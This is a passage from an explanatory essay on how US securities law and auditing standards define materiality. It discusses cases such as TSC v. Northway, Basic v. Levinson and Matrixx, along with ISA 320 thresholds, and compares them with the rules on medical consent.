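Northway also complained about the price. The proxy statement reported that an investment bank, Hornblower, considered the deal fair, partly because shareholders would receive a substantial premium over the market value of their shares. Readers could work out the premium from a table of recent prices, which listed each National warrant at $5.25. But Hornblower had valued the warrants at only about $3.50 each, because there were 487,000 of them on the market and National was about to issue some 2.6 million more.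 At that value, the premium on TSC's ordinary shares fell from 22% to 2%.

A federal appeals court ruled for Northway on these points without a trial. It defined material facts as all those that a reasonable shareholder "might consider important". In *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling. The judges said everyone agreed that the reasonable investor's view was the one that counted. Courts disagreed only about how much a fact had to matter to that investor. The Supreme Court set a higher threshold. For an omission to be material, there must be a "substantial likelihood" that a reasonable shareholder "would" treat the missing fact as important when choosing how to vote. (American auditing standards have since borrowed this wording.)

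The fact only needs to have had "actual significance" in the reasonable shareholder's deliberations, even if it would not have changed her vote. The warrants could be material even if a shareholder who read about them would recalculate her premium and still vote yes.

The judges accepted that the ideal test might be whether the shareholders would have approved the deal if they had known everything, but nobody can establish that with certainty. They thought shareholders should get the benefit of the doubt, since managers control what goes into a proxy statement. Mills v. Electric Auto-Lite (1970) had already ruled that shareholders need not prove that an omission changed the result. Once they show that the omission was material, they need only show that the deal could not have gone ahead without the vote. Patients, by contrast, must prove causation as well as materiality. Because much more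 depends on materiality in a proxy case, a low threshold does more damage there.

### The total mix

The Supreme Court also phrased its test as requiring a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would have thought the missing fact "significantly altered the 'total mix' of information made available". How much a fact matters therefore depends on what the reader already knows.

The proxy statement prominently disclosed to TSC's shareholders that National owned 34% of TSC, that five of TSC's ten directors were National's nominees, and what jobs those nominees held at National. A shareholder who knew this could already see that National had influence over the board negotiating on her behalf. The news that one nominee also chaired TSC's board and another chaired a committee might not have added much. The Supreme Court said the proxy statement would unquestionably have been materially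 misleading if the companies had also left out the 34% stake and the nominees.

The warrants were a harder case. The companies pointed out that TSC's share price had risen between early October, when they set the terms, and November, when they sent out the proxy statement. They attributed the rise to investors hearing about the deal. Even with the warrants valued at $3.50, the premium on ordinary shares was 14% over the early October price. The judges left a jury to decide whether readers would have calculated a larger premium from the November prices and whether the difference mattered. They held only that reasonable people could disagree about whether the omissions were material, so Northway could not win without a trial.

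### An avalanche of trivia

The Supreme Court rejected the word "might" because almost any fact might matter to a reasonable person. Companies can owe very large sums for a misleading proxy statement, so under a low threshold, managers afraid of liability would disclose everything and "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". The UK Supreme Court had a similar worry about doctors who bombard patients with technical detail. But a company doesn't see its shareholders read a proxy statement, so it can't notice their confusion and explain again as a doctor can.

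The judges cited no evidence that longer documents lead to worse votes. The argument is plausible, but companies can stretch it to cover facts that are merely awkward to explain. The Supreme Court rejected one such attempt in *Basic, Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), a case about secret merger talks. Some courts had reasoned that news of early talks would mislead investors because such talks often fail. The Supreme Court, quoting an appeals court, replied that this "assumes that investors are nitwits" who can't understand that a merger may fall through. Information overload is a reason to leave out facts that don't matter, but a poor reason to leave out an important fact because it is uncertain.

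The same argument is much stronger against a subjective standard. Suppose a company has 10,000 shareholders, each with one private concern that no reasonable investor shares. A doctor with 10,000 such patients could address each concern in a sentence or two at that patient's appointment. The company writes one document for all its shareholders, so each would have to read past 9,999 items meant for other people to find her own. Limiting disclosure to concerns the company knows about would not help much, because any shareholder could write the company a letter about hers.

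### Facts about an uncertain future

Basic, a company that made heat-resistant materials for the steel industry, began talking to Combustion Engineering about a merger in September 1976. Over the next two years it publicly denied three times that it was negotiating or knew of any reason for the heavy trading in its shares. In December 1978 Basic's board endorsed Combustion's offer of $46 a share. Shareholders who had sold after the first denial sued because they had missed the higher price.

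Basic argued that merger talks were immaterial until the companies had agreed on the price and structure of the deal. Under this rule, managers would know exactly when the talks became material. The U.S. Supreme Court thought that this convenience didn't justify excluding information that a reasonable investor would want. It also thought that the need for secrecy was irrelevant, since secrecy affects when a company must speak and not how much the information matters, and Basic could have said "no comment".

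For uncertain events, the judges adopted the test from SEC v. Texas Gulf Sulphur (1968). Under that test, materiality depends on how likely the event is, balanced against how much it would affect the company.

Some figures from the case can show how this works. Basic's shares were trading at about $20 when it made its first denial. Suppose they are worth $20 if there is no merger and $46 if there is one, and that the chance of a merger is 10%. An investor who knew this would value a share at

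0.9 × $20 + 0.1 × $46 = $22.60,

which is 13% more than someone who believed the denial. Now suppose that Basic also has a 90% chance of winning a contract that would add 50 cents to the value of each share. That prospect is worth 45 cents, or a little over 2%. The merger is much less likely than the contract but matters more to an investor. If the chance of a merger were only 1%, it would add 26 cents, and the contract would matter more.

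The Supreme Court listed the kinds of evidence judges should weigh, but didn't tell them to multiply probability by magnitude or say how large the result must be. Board resolutions, instructions to investment banks and actual negotiations all suggest that a merger is likely. The sizes of the two companies and the possible premium help show how much it would matter. The Court agreed with an earlier opinion that being bought is the most important thing that can happen to a small company, "to wit, its death", so talks about it can become material early. Multiplication may also understate extreme outcomes, because a reasonable investor may worry about a 1% chance of losing everything more than the arithmetic suggests, just as Maree Whitaker would have worried about a 1 in 14,000 chance of going blind.

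The appeals court had gone to the opposite extreme from Basic. It held that talks became material once the company denied them, because the denial was then untrue. The Supreme Court rejected this too, because a false statement does not break the rule if the fact it misrepresents would not matter to a reasonable investor.

### Eleven people who lost their sense of smell

Companies tried again to get a clear rule in *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano* (2011). Matrixx sold Zicam, a cold remedy that reportedly accounted for about 70% of its sales. According to the investors who sued, researchers had been telling the company since 1999 about patients who lost their sense of smell after using Zicam, and about older studies suggesting that zinc in the nose could be harmful. In September 2003, doctors planned a conference presentation describing one such patient in detail and ten others with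 similar symptoms. Matrixx forbade them to use the product's name.

The next month, Matrixx told investors that Zicam was "poised for growth" and that revenue would rise by more than 50%. It later raised the forecast to 80%. In an official filing that November, Matrixx warned that lawsuits over its products could harm the business, but did not mention that two customers had already filed one.

Matrixx argued that the reports could not be material because there were too few to be statistically significant, or roughly, too few to rule out chance. Some people who take any popular cold remedy will lose their sense of smell for unrelated reasons. The Supreme Court accepted that the mere existence of such reports is not enough. But according to the Congressional Research Service's *Duty to Disclose to Shareholders* (2011), the Court held that the "something more" could come from "the source, content,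 and context of the reports" as well as from statistics. Doctors and drug regulators often act on evidence that falls short of statistical significance, so a reasonable investor may too.

The probability and magnitude test helps explain why. The complaints mattered to an investor in Matrixx whether or not zinc destroys the sense of smell, because regulators or juries might decide that it did, and most of the company's sales depended on one product. When a news agency reported in January 2004 that the US Food and Drug Administration was looking into the complaints, Matrixx's shares fell from $13.55 to $11.97, or about 12%.

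The ruling allowed the investors' claim to go ahead, without deciding whether Matrixx had misled anyone. It also confirmed that Rule 10b-5, the general antifraud rule, does not require a company to publish every material fact, only what is necessary to stop its own statements from misleading people. If Matrixx had said nothing about growth, it might have been free to say nothing about the complaints. A surgeon's duty to warn a patient is different, because it applies even if the surgeon has said nothing about the operation.

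### How investors can rely on a statement they never read

Investors who sue for fraud under Rule 10b-5 must also prove reliance, meaning that the false statement affected their decision to trade. Reliance connects the deception to the loss, much as causation does in medical cases. This requirement is a serious obstacle for small shareholders, most of whom have lost too little to sue alone. If each had to prove what she read and believed, those individual questions would outweigh the ones they had in common, and a court would not let them sue as a group.

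In Basic, the U.S. Supreme Court accepted a way around this. In a large and active market, the price of a share reflects public information about the company, so a lie about something material distorts the price. Investors generally trust the market price when they trade, so a court can presume that they relied on the lie, even if they never heard it.

The company can rebut the presumption by showing that the misstatement did not affect the price at which investors traded, for example because the professionals who set the price knew the truth or the real news had leaked out. It can also defeat one investor's claim by showing that she would have traded anyway.

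This method needs an objective standard of materiality. *Amgen Inc. v. Connecticut Retirement Plans and Trust Funds* (2013) concerned a drug company accused of misleading investors about the safety of two of its main products. The Supreme Court held that investors need not prove materiality before a court lets them sue as a group. Because the standard is objective, a statement is material for all of them or for none, so the group "will prevail or fail in unison". Under a subjective standard, the court would have to ask each member what she cared about, and few group claims would survive. Part of the case for the reasonable investor is therefore practical, since it lets a court decide materiality once for thousands of people.

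Justice White dissented from the part of Basic that adopted this shortcut. He doubted that judges were equipped to build law on economic theories about markets. He pointed out that Basic's shares had risen from $20 to just over $30 during the period of the denials, which suggests that many investors did not believe them. Someone who bought shares because he thought the company was lying could later claim to have trusted the price. White also suspected that innocent investors would often pay for such claims, since the company would be paying damages with its current shareholders' money.

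### Analyst, saver or share price

The Supreme Court has never described the reasonable investor in much detail. She could be a trained analyst who reads every page, an ordinary saver who reads a few, or just a stand-in for the market price. An omission that is trivial to one could be serious to another. In TSC, an analyst could probably have seen from the terms of the deal that issuing so many new warrants would push their price down, so Hornblower's omitted lower figure would have told her little. An ordinary saver might have multiplied the warrants by $5.25 and stopped there.

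Critics say that judges in practice treat the reasonable investor as an analyst. Hoffman (2006), in *The "Duty" To Be a Rational Shareholder*, argues that courts have in effect imposed a duty on shareholders to behave rationally. He studied about 500 cases and found that judges very often rule that information was immaterial, a pattern that has been stable over time. Experiments suggest that women and members of minorities have different attitudes to financial risk from white men, so Hoffman warns that the duty may favour white male investors.

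His count is good evidence of what judges do but weaker evidence that they are wrong about investors, because it doesn't compare their rulings with what investors consider important. Judges might also find many statements immaterial because lawyers file many weak claims. The concern about risk is more specific. If a cautious saver would want to hear about a small chance of a large loss and a bolder one would not, a judge who imagines only the bolder one will call the information immaterial.

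Lin (2015), in *Reasonable Investor(s)*, objects more broadly to the idea of a single reasonable investor, which he calls "elegantly false", and wants regulators to recognise and protect several types. Investors do differ in this way, but his proposal is hard to apply to a document they all share. If a fact is material whenever any one type would want it, companies will have to disclose more, which revives the Supreme Court's worry about trivia. If courts apply a separate standard to each type, the same statement can be misleading for some of the people who bought shares that day and not for others, so their claims can no longer succeed or fail together.

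Judging materiality by the share price would avoid having to imagine a reasonable investor. In *The Two Faces of Materiality* (2013), Booth points out that courts have used two definitions that seem to conflict. Under TSC, a fact can be material without changing anyone's decision. But courts have also treated a fact as material if it affects the share price, which moves only if some people change their decisions. Booth thinks the definitions are compatible because one describes an individual and the other describes investors as a group. Some reasonable investors will react to a material fact and others won't, but enough must react to move the price.

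Booth also notes that the TSC test was designed for votes, where people differ, and fits less well in a market where everyone trades at the same price. Price evidence, such as the fall in Matrixx's shares, is useful in court, but it has limits as a definition of materiality. A company has to decide what to disclose before the market reacts, so it must still predict what investors will care about. And prices reflect bad reasons as well as good ones. If enough superstitious people sold their shares because of an omen, the omen would count as material under a pure price test.

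*The "Reasonable Investor" of Federal Securities Law* (Rose, 2021) describes a long argument between critics, who find the standard too uncertain, and defenders, who reply that any clear line would leave out things investors need. The Basic and Matrixx cases support the defenders. If merger talks were material only once the price was agreed, Basic could have lied about serious talks, and a rule based on statistical significance would have allowed Matrixx to ignore doctors' reports.

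But Rose also criticizes the standard. She finds that uncertainty about the reasonable investor is "both greater and more pernicious" than uncertainty about the reasonable person in accident cases. One likely reason is that most jurors have crossed a road or driven a car, while few have valued a warrant. The uncertainty also does a lot of harm, because securities cases make up nearly half of all class actions in the federal courts. Rose proposes that the law define the reasonable investor, and that courts decide materiality early but on the basis of evidence. Defining the reasonable investor would make the standard more predictable, though it would also force lawmakers to say openly which real investors the standard doesn't protect.

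### A pacifist shareholder

Suppose a pacifist is thinking of buying shares in a company that makes valves. She writes to tell the company that she will not own any business that supplies weapons manufacturers. The company's next annual report states that it has no military customers, and she buys the shares. In fact, it sells valves to a missile maker under a contract that brings in 0.1% of its revenue.

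The contract would be material under the two-limb test in the Restatement of Torts, because the company knew that she considered it important, but it probably is not material under the securities rule. A reasonable investor interested in returns would hardly notice 0.1% of revenue, and after Basic the fact that the company lied does not make the contract material. Her letter makes no difference either, because the U.S. Supreme Court said in the same case that it could find no authority for varying the standard according to who is suing.

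In Amgen, the U.S. Supreme Court gave a less sympathetic example of an unusual investor, someone who sells her shares because the chief executive says that a black cat crossed his path. She has no claim because it was unreasonable to rely on that statement. A federal appeals court took a similar approach in 2018 when it overturned the conviction of Jesse Litvak, a bond trader who had lied to customers about what his firm had paid for mortgage bonds. One customer had testified that he thought Litvak was acting as his agent, which was untrue. The court held that the jury might have relied on this mistaken belief, which was no guide to what a reasonable investor would think. *Who is the “reasonable investor”?*, an earlier article on the Litvak litigation, had suggested that courts might give more weight to how sophisticated the investors in a particular market are. The 2018 decision is consistent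 with this suggestion, which would adjust the reasonable investor to fit the market but would not help someone whose concern is unusual within her own market.

The pacifist has a considered objection, not a superstition or a mistake, and would have acted on it. It seems wrong to treat her like the investor who fears black cats, but the standard has no separate category for sincere concerns that aren't financial.

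Even if a court agreed that the contract was material, she would still have to prove reliance and economic loss. She could prove reliance directly, since she read the statement and bought the shares because of it. Economic loss would be harder to prove. If the share price stayed the same when the truth came out, she could sell her shares for what they would have been worth anyway. She would have lost the ability to keep her money out of weapons, but damages under Rule 10b-5 do not cover that.

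Ethical concerns can still become material indirectly. If enough customers or investors share the pacifist's view, news of the contract will reduce sales or lower the share price, so even an investor who cares only about money will want to know about it. More directly, courts could accept that reasonable investors care about some things besides money. *The Reasonable Investor and Climate-Related Information* argues that the idea of a reasonable investor is already "evolving" on climate change, and that this may affect what courts consider material.

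The SEC's position on climate change has moved in the other direction. In 2024 it adopted rules that would have required companies to report climate risks likely to have a material effect on their business. In March 2025, after a change of government, it voted to stop defending those rules in court. Even those rules would have done little for an investor who objects to a company's emissions whether or not they threaten its profits. Like the pacifist, she has to wait until enough other people share her concern, however clearly she has explained it to the company.

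## Why do auditors leave out the needs of individual users?

The valve company must also publish accounts every year, and investors would have little reason to trust them without an outside check. An auditor is an independent accountant who examines a company's accounts and gives an opinion on whether they are free from material misstatements, such as wrong or missing figures. Auditors don't check every transaction. Their opinion offers "reasonable assurance", not certainty, and they sometimes approve accounts that are materially wrong.

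An auditor has to judge who reads the accounts and what matters to them in order to decide what to check and which errors to let pass. Auditors consider the needs that readers have in common and ignore needs specific to one reader, even if they know about them.

### Readers as a group

Auditors in many countries follow International Standard on Auditing (ISA) 320. The UK edition, the Financial Reporting Council's *ISA (UK) 320 (Revised June 2016) (Updated September 2025)* (2025), treats a misstatement as material if it "could reasonably be expected to influence the economic decisions of users". Auditors judge this from the needs that users share, and don't consider the effect on "specific individual users, whose needs may vary widely". The Australian edition, from the Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, contains the same sentence.

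ISA 320 therefore has no subjective standard. A letter like the pacifist's would not change the auditor's judgment of materiality unless users in general shared her concern.

The standard also lets auditors assume that users know something about business and accounting, study the accounts with reasonable diligence, accept that estimates are uncertain, and make reasonable decisions. Auditors can also assume users understand that they work to a level of materiality and don't look for every error.

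Auditors of companies listed in the United States follow the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's *AS 2105*, which takes its concept of a reasonable investor from the TSC case. The American standard describes one imaginary person and the international standard describes a group, but neither accounts for a real person with unusual concerns.

Companies apply a similar idea when they write their accounts. Many follow the rules of the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB). *IFRS Practice Statement 2 Making Materiality Judgements*, the IFRS Foundation's guidance on those rules, describes information as material if omitting, misstating or obscuring it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of the "primary users". These are existing and potential investors, lenders and other creditors who cannot make the company give them information directly. Regulators and members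 of the public may also read the accounts, but they are not the main readers companies write for.

The guidance gives the example of a company with twenty investors, who each hold 5% of the votes. One of them runs another business in a place where the company operates. She would like to know how much the company spends there, but the others wouldn't care. The company can leave the figure out, even though it knows she wants it.

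The IASB's *Definition of Material (Amendments to IAS 1 and IAS 8)* (2018) set the current wording. The old definition covered anything that "could" influence users, and some people told the board that almost anything could influence somebody. Others wanted to replace "could" with "would". The board refused because companies might then treat information as immaterial until someone proved that it would affect decisions. It chose "could reasonably be expected to influence" and specified "primary" users so that companies would not try to serve every possible reader. It added "obscuring" because a company can hide an important fact among trivial ones as effectively as by omitting it.

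Unlike the "total mix" test, the IASB's rules require a company to include material information in its accounts even if readers already know it from another source, such as the company's own press release.

ISA 320 gives little reason for ignoring individual users except that their needs vary widely, but there are also good practical reasons. Auditors don't know who all the users are. Some are potential investors who may not have heard of the company yet, so auditors can't ask them what they care about.

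Serving every individual would also cost a lot. Suppose 999 of a company's 1,000 shareholders would not mind an error below £500,000, while the other wants a particular factory's spending to be correct to within £1,000. To satisfy her, the auditor would have to check that factory's spending 500 times more precisely, and the other shareholders would bear most of the cost. Another shareholder might then want the same precision for a different factory.

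### Whether the group has anything in common

The needs of "users as a group" may not match those of any actual user. A furniture maker's shareholders may care about its growth over ten years, its bank about the security for a loan, and its timber supplier about whether it can pay next month's bill. If their common needs are only the ones they all share, the accounts could leave out most of what each wants to know. If the auditor averages their needs, the result may be a composite that matches no real reader, like the reasonable person in Tobia's data.

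The IFRS Foundation avoids both problems by telling companies to identify separately the needs that investors share, those that lenders share and those that other creditors share, and to try to meet all of them. The supplier's interest in next month's cash therefore counts even if no shareholder has it.

This deals well with the differences between banks and shareholders, but less well with differences within each category. Pension funds and day traders are both investors, but they want different things. In the example of the twenty investors, a need that only one of them has doesn't count. If eight had wanted the local spending figure, the company would have had to use its judgement.

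The reply also doesn't help the investor who runs the other business. The IFRS Foundation accepts that accounts written for everyone "do not, and cannot, provide all the information" that users need. The investor can ask the company privately, but primary users are by definition people who can't require it to answer.

### From a reader to a number

Unlike a surgeon, who can decide what to disclose one risk at a time, an auditor has to plan weeks of testing before finding any errors. The auditor therefore turns the imagined reader's concerns into an amount of money. The PCAOB's standard AS 2105 requires the materiality level for the accounts as a whole to be "a specified amount".

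Suppose the furniture maker has a profit before tax of £10 million. The auditor chooses a benchmark, a figure from the accounts that readers tend to watch, and takes a percentage of it. In ISA 320, 5% of profit before tax is an example of what an auditor might choose for a profit-making manufacturer, which gives

5% × £10,000,000 = £500,000.

This is the overall materiality. The auditor sets several lower amounts as well, and the ones here are invented.

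| Amount | Figure | What the auditor uses it for |
|---|---|---|
| Overall materiality | £500,000 | Judging whether the accounts as a whole are materially wrong |
| Performance materiality | £350,000 | Deciding how thoroughly to test each part of the accounts |
| Lower level for directors' pay | £50,000 | Testing an item where readers care about smaller errors |
| Clearly trivial threshold | £25,000 | Deciding which errors are too small to record |

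The £500,000 depends on the auditor's choice of benchmark. ISA 320 also gives 1% of revenue as an example for a not-for-profit organisation. If the furniture maker had revenue of £150 million and its auditor used that benchmark, overall materiality would be £1.5 million, three times as high. Profit is usually the better benchmark for a for-profit business, because its investors watch profit. But if the company earned only £1 million in one terrible year, 5% would be £50,000. The auditor might then use the company's normal profit instead, because one bad year probably wouldn't make readers ten times as sensitive to errors.

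Auditors set performance materiality below overall materiality because they miss some errors. If the auditor designed every test to catch errors of £500,000, the tests could miss a £400,000 error in the value of unsold furniture and a £380,000 error in what customers owe. Neither is material alone, but together they misstate the accounts by £780,000. Tests designed to catch errors of £350,000 should find both. They could still miss two errors of £300,000, so the lower figure reduces this danger but doesn't remove it. The FRC calls the danger aggregation risk, the probability that uncorrected and undetected errors add up to more than overall materiality. US auditors use an amount called tolerable misstatement for the same purpose.

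The clearly trivial threshold, which the accountants' professional body ICAEW covers in its guidance on applying materiality, saves auditors work. In this example, an auditor who finds a £3,000 mistake in a travel claim need not add it to the list of errors. The threshold has to be low enough that the ignored errors would not matter even when added together, since 21 errors of £24,000 come to £504,000.

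### Adding errors together

Suppose the auditor finds these errors, all of which make the furniture maker's profit look higher than it was.

| Error | Effect on profit |
|---|---|
| Sales recorded before delivery | +£180,000 |
| Unsold furniture valued too high | +£150,000 |
| Supplier bills left out | +£120,000 |
| Debts that customers will probably never pay | +£90,000 |
| Total | +£540,000 |

Each of the four errors is well below overall materiality of £500,000, but together they overstate profit by more than that. An auditor who judged each error only on its own would approve the accounts, so the auditor has to judge the total too. If the company corrects only the unpaid debts, the remaining errors total £450,000, which is below overall materiality, but undetected errors of just over £50,000 would take the total past it. A cautious auditor would press for more corrections.

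Adding errors together can also hide them. If the company overstates both its sales and its costs by £2 million, its profit is correct but readers get a false idea of how much furniture it sells. In *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), the SEC's staff advised companies and auditors to consider each error separately before combining them, because a material error remains material even if another error offsets it. They also warned about errors that recur. If the company overvalues its unsold furniture by a further £200,000 every year, the overvaluation passes £500,000 in the third year, although no single year's addition would be material.

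The auditor must also revise the thresholds if new information would have led to different ones. If the furniture maker's profit turns out to be £6 million instead of £10 million, 5% of it is only £300,000. Errors that seemed tolerable when the audit began may now be material, and the auditor may have to do more testing.

### Small errors that matter

The SEC's staff wrote the bulletin because some companies were judging materiality by the percentage alone. According to an SEC press release, a growing number were using supposedly immaterial adjustments to manage the profits they reported. A company that knew its auditor would accept anything under 5% could add £490,000 to a £10 million profit and call it immaterial.

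The bulletin considers a company whose errors overstate its profit by 4%. The managers and the auditor conclude that this is acceptable because no item is wrong by more than 5%. The staff disagreed. They accepted 5% as a first step, but said that relying only on a percentage "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law". (The bulletin gives the staff's interpretation and is not a formal rule.)

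They listed circumstances that can make a small error material, such as when it turns a loss into a profit, hides a failure to meet analysts' forecasts, or affects a part of the business that managers have described as important to its future. An error can also matter because of what depends on the misstated figure. Suppose the furniture maker's bank can demand repayment of its loan if annual profit falls below £10 million. The true profit is £9.97 million, but a £30,000 error raises the reported profit to £10 million. The error is only 0.3% of profit, yet it hides the bank's right to demand repayment. A bonus for managers when profit reaches £10 million would be another reason to treat the error as material.

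Some errors matter even though they don't change profit. If the company pays a £10,000 bribe and records it as a consultant's fee, total costs are correct and the amount is below the clearly trivial threshold. But concealing an unlawful transaction is on the staff's list.

The staff regarded dishonesty as evidence that an error is material, but did not think it made an error material by itself. Managers who deliberately misstate a figure to improve reported profits presumably expect investors to care about the difference. US companies must also keep records that are accurate in "reasonable detail", a duty that does not depend on what is material to investors. A company can therefore break the law by deliberately recording a false figure that is too small to matter to investors.

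Under both ISA 320 and AS 2105, auditors consider an error's nature and circumstances once they have found it, but neither standard requires them to design tests that would find every error that matters only because of its nature. An auditor who finds the £10,000 bribe can't dismiss it as small, but may never find it because most of the testing depends on the thresholds.

When auditors expect readers to care about smaller amounts in one part of the accounts, they must set a lower threshold for that part, such as the £50,000 for directors' pay. ISA 320 gives directors' pay, deals with related parties and a drug company's research spending as examples. AS 2105 has a similar rule. These lower thresholds make the audit more sensitive to what users want, but only if a concern is common enough for the auditor to expect it, so one shareholder's interest in a single factory still doesn't count.

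The SEC's staff also limited their list to reasons connected with a company's finances. They expressly left open whether something can be material to investors for other reasons, so the bulletin would not help the pacifist.

### How well auditors judge what users want

Ignoring individuals is easier to defend if auditors judge the group's needs accurately, but auditors disagree with one another about what is material. Bernardi and Arnold gave the same case to 494 managers and senior staff at five of the Big Six accounting firms. They randomly told participants that the client was honest and competent, that it was neither, or nothing about its character. The auditors' estimates of materiality varied with this description, their own experience and the firm they worked for. A client's dishonesty is a good reason for caution, but it is harder to see why the size of error that matters to investors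 should depend on which firm does the audit.

Practitioners show some agreement on rules of thumb, but the figure they favour is not always 5%. Chong, in *Materiality Thresholds in Accounting and Auditing Some UK Evidence*, interviewed 12 auditors and 14 other people, including finance directors, a banker and a lawyer. Their favourite threshold was 10% of profit before tax, which would allow the furniture maker errors of up to £1 million. The sample is tiny, but it shows that respectable practitioners can start from a figure twice as high as the example in ISA 320.

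Users seem to want more information than auditors expect. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Comparing Auditors’ and Users’ Materiality Judgments* (2023), the accounting professors Marcus Doxey and Chez Sealy describe an experiment in which users rated every disclosure as more material than auditors did. The gap was larger for environmental and social information than for financial information. Auditors, unlike users, rated disclosures with numbers as more material than disclosures in words. They also rated the same information as less material when they had to do less work to verify it, which should make no difference to how much a reader cares about it.

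The ratings may exaggerate the gap, because users in an experiment don't have to pay for the extra auditing or read the longer accounts. If they did, they might be less demanding. But CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, also reports that users generally have lower thresholds than auditors and the people who prepare accounts. In its surveys in 2010 and 2012, 76% of respondents said they did not see obviously immaterial information in companies' disclosures, so the fear of overwhelming readers with trivial information may be exaggerated too.

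These findings suggest that auditors' thresholds may be too high even for ordinary users, who would then get less accurate accounts than they want. This problem is separate from the exclusion of unusual readers.

### Whether to publish the threshold

Auditors could reduce the gap by telling readers what threshold they used. For a long time they did not, and Brennan and Gray's research review, *The Impact of Materiality*, called materiality "accounting's best kept secret". Auditors in the UK and the Netherlands must now publish their overall materiality. The FRC argued that this would help investors see how materiality affects an audit. The PCAOB and the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes the ISAs, decided not to require this disclosure. Some respondents to the PCAOB's consultation had warned that auditors would struggle to choose which of their several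 thresholds to publish.

Christensen, Eilifsen and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of audit materiality disclosures on investors' decision making*, tested whether disclosing the materiality threshold helps investors. They asked 246 professional investors in the United States and the UK to evaluate a company. Some saw an audit report with no threshold, while others saw a report with a threshold of 4% or 10% of profit before tax. Disclosing the threshold had no effect on whether they would raise or cut their investment. Investors who saw the 10% threshold were slightly more likely than those who saw 4% to increase their investment, although a higher threshold usually means a less thorough audit.

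Perhaps these investors took a low threshold as a sign that the auditor thought the company was risky. The researchers checked this in two further experiments with 91 UK investors, telling them whether the company's risks had increased or stayed the same. The investors made the same decisions whether the auditor had raised or lowered the threshold. Fewer than 10% of participants correctly answered questions about how materiality relates to the auditor's effort and the risk of misstatement. ISA 320 lets auditors assume that users understand that audits have a level of materiality, but most of these professionals didn't understand what the level meant.

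Other evidence is mixed. Christensen and colleagues cite one study of UK audit reports in which investors did not react to published thresholds and another in which the thresholds influenced share prices. They also cite an experiment in which a published threshold helped investors judge how uncertain a complicated estimate was. Publication may therefore help with some tasks, but investors would need a better explanation of the threshold.

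Publishing the threshold could also make it easier for managers to keep false figures just below it. This objection is weaker in the European Union, where auditors already have to report their threshold to the company's audit committee, the part of its board that oversees the audit, so publication mainly informs people outside the company. Lawsuits are another concern. *Materiality disclosure and litigation risks*, a Canadian survey, found that auditors and users disagreed about disclosing materiality and about the risk of litigation. Only 167 of 501 questionnaires came back, so the people who replied may have had stronger views than those who didn't.

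In the CFA Institute surveys, 82% of investors supported disclosing how auditors decide what is material. Explaining the reasons for a threshold might help readers more than the figure alone, which is what Christensen and colleagues tested, because readers could compare what the auditor thinks matters to them with what does.

### The rules in 2026

The IAASB plans to revise ISA 320 but has not started. The IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026), updated in March, schedules the project to begin in 2027 with research and a formal proposal. A draft for public comment and a final standard would follow. The IAASB's *Latest On Our Projects* (2026), updated in October, does not yet list the project. The work plan doesn't indicate whether the board will reconsider the sentence that excludes individual users.

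Accounting rules continue to focus on groups of users. IFRS 18 will replace IAS 1, which contained the IASB's 2018 definition of material, for financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2027, according to Forvis Mazars' *From IAS 1 to IFRS 18*. The new standard's definition is similar. IPSASB, the international board for government accounting, has also moved closer to the IASB's wording. Its *Definition of Material* (2025) adds "primary" before "users" and replaces "could influence" with "could reasonably be expected to influence". These changes also take effect on 1 January 2027.

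## Why do the three fields answer differently?

The table compares the rules in Montgomery, the TSC case and ISA 320.

| | Medical consent (UK) | Securities disclosure (US) | Auditing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what to disclose | The doctor | The company | The company, with an auditor checking |
| Number of recipients | One | Thousands, including future buyers | Everyone who uses the accounts |
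| Can they talk first? | Yes | Rarely | Rarely |
| Whose view counts | A reasonable person in the patient's position, or this patient if the doctor knew or should have known of her concern | A reasonable investor | Users as a group |
| How much the fact must matter | The person would be likely to attach significance to it | A substantial likelihood that the investor would think it important | It could reasonably be expected to influence economic decisions |
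| How errors come to light | A patient suffers harm and sues | The truth comes out, and investors or the SEC sue | The auditor's tests find them, or they surface later |

Only the medical rule takes account of one recipient's unusual concern. Four differences between the fields might explain why, but each accounts for only part of the pattern.

### The number of recipients

A doctor advises one patient, while a company writes one document for everybody, so each item it adds for one shareholder takes up the others' time. This explains much of securities law and auditing, but not the disagreements within medicine, where a court can consider the single patient's own concerns but doesn't have to. Bolam and Canterbury were each a single patient with a doctor to warn them, yet the English judge relied on the profession's view and the American judges on a reasonable person's.

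The standard in securities law doesn't strictly depend on the number of people involved either. In Landreth Timber v Landreth (1985), the US Supreme Court held that federal securities law covers the private sale of all the shares in a family lumber business. The seller in such a deal may spend months with one buyer, yet materiality still depends on what a reasonable investor would think. Similarly, the auditor of a company with three shareholders must consider the needs of "users as a group". These rules apply even when few people are involved, though lawmakers may have had large groups in mind when they chose them.

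### Whether the two sides can talk

Montgomery could tell her obstetrician that she was worried about the size of her baby, and the obstetrician could ask her more. The second limb of the medical test relies on exchanges like these. Accounting defines primary users partly by the lack of such exchanges.

But companies do hear from investors, in meetings and through letters, including the pacifist's. Regulation FD, an SEC rule from 2000, requires a listed company that privately tells analysts or certain investors something material to tell the public too. That rule would not stop the valve company from answering the pacifist, because its missile contract is probably immaterial. The company could easily tell her the truth, so difficulty in communicating doesn't explain why her letter has no effect on what counts as material.

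It also does not explain the American medical rule. Canterbury's mother asked the surgeon whether the operation was serious, and the D.C. Circuit still chose a reasonable-person standard.

### Knowing the rule in advance

Doctors, companies and auditors all have to act before they know what will go wrong. The problem is greatest for auditors, because they must set a monetary threshold before testing and cannot base it on the private wishes of readers they have never met. The D.C. Circuit gave a similar reason for refusing to make doctors guess what each patient considered important.

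This is a strong argument against a purely subjective standard, but it doesn't help us choose between a reasonable-person standard and a two-limb test. Under the two-limb test, a discloser is responsible only for concerns they knew or should have known about, so they can also apply that test in advance.

Courts have also given up some predictability for other aims, as the US Supreme Court did in Basic and the UK Supreme Court did in Montgomery.

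### Distrust of what people say after a loss

People who have lost something have a reason to say that a warning would have stopped them. The D.C. Circuit worried about this with a single patient, and the problem is worse in a stock market, where thousands of people can make the same claim and those whose shares rose have no reason to sue. The problem hardly arises in auditing, because auditors decide what is material before anyone has lost anything, and they don't take evidence from shareholders about what they would have done.

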